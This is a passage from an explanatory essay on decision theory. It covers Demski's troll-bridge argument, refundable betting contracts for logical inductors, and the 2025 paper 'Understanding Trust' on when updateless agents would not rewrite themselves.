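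A reader suggested a different troll, which blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent, where X is a system of reasoning, separate from PA, that supplies the agent's counterfactuals. If X resembles ordinary logic closely enough, the whole proof also works inside X. Demski agreed that X must be too weak for this, which is why he wants so few rules for counterfactuals. He also agreed that an agent with unfortunate starting beliefs could come to trust something like PA in its counterfactual reasoning and fall for the argument. He wanted to make crossing permissible for a rational agent and didn't claim to have made it compulsory.

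### Bets with refunds

One could build such an agent by basing its expectations on the refundable contracts that Demski suggested for logical inductors, instead of on conditional bets made from ordinary shares.

Suppose a contract on a successful crossing costs 97 cents. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and succeeds, pays nothing if the agent crosses and fails, and refunds the 97 cents if the agent doesn't cross. A trader who trusts a proof of failure can sell this contract, but makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If that never happens, the trader never profits, and the price can follow the record of safe crossings. The standard algorithm lets traders sell without limit when they have a proof, so the market would also have to prevent that.

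Refunds would help with learning too. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, suppose the physical hypothesis sets the prices at $5 for one box and $6 for both. A trader who backs the rival hypothesis buys the first contract and sells the second. The trader gains $5 on the first contract if the agent takes one box, or $5 on the second if the agent takes both, and the other contract is cancelled. The trader therefore makes money for the rival hypothesis every time, and the untested estimate of 11 doesn't reduce those gains.

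All this requires giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability. Once PA has proved that crossing fails, the formula gives success a probability of zero given crossing, but the contract can still cost 97 cents. Some philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because it can't handle conditions of probability zero, but Demski thinks they generally accept it when the condition has nonzero probability.

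Another bookmaker can therefore exploit the agent by selling it the contract for 97 cents and buying a share in "crosses and succeeds" from it for nothing. If the agent crosses, the bookmaker gains 97 cents whether or not the agent succeeds. If it doesn't cross, nobody gains or loses. As before, the defence must be that the proof never appears, so the two prices never actually differ.

The agent would still need the chicken rule, since it can't learn what an action is worth from a contract that is always refunded. The rule started the trouble at the bridge, but the proof requires the rule to be the only possible reason for crossing, and here the price of the contract could be another.

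Demski had not built any of this in 2021. He described his post as a snapshot of unfinished work and admitted in the comments that the contract sounded like "a huge hack".

### Does later work on self-trust help?

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, asks when an agent that could rewrite itself would not want to. In the paper's terms, a property "tiles" if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it. CDT doesn't tile, because a CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would rather become a one-boxer. This is another reason to want counterfactuals that agree with conditional expectations, and it doesn't rely on bookmakers.

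Their theorems are about two versions of updateless decision theory. In one, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem for this version assumes that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself is then worth the same as some policy that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

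This is easy to prove but unrealistic, since no agent can settle in advance what it will do in every situation. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has to press a button twice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it presses red.

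Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.0 agent doesn't prefer to rewrite itself either, but need stronger assumptions. There must be no coordination problems of this kind, each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must know which decision rule it follows. Before it knows which option is best, the agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as that option. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move, and consider the assumption a weakness.

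These theorems don't model RCDT or the refundable contract. They score actions and policies by ordinary conditional expectations, so counterfactuals can't differ from those expectations. The fairness assumptions also exclude the troll, which treats agents differently depending on why they crossed the bridge. In 2021 Demski hoped to show that RCDT tiles in Newcomb-like problems where permissive CDT doesn't, but *Understanding Trust* doesn't make that comparison.

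Demski and colleagues sketch how the results might extend to agents that are uncertain about logic, using a modified logical inductor, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Such an agent would condition on its own actions while finding proofs about itself, and the bridge argument requires little more than that.
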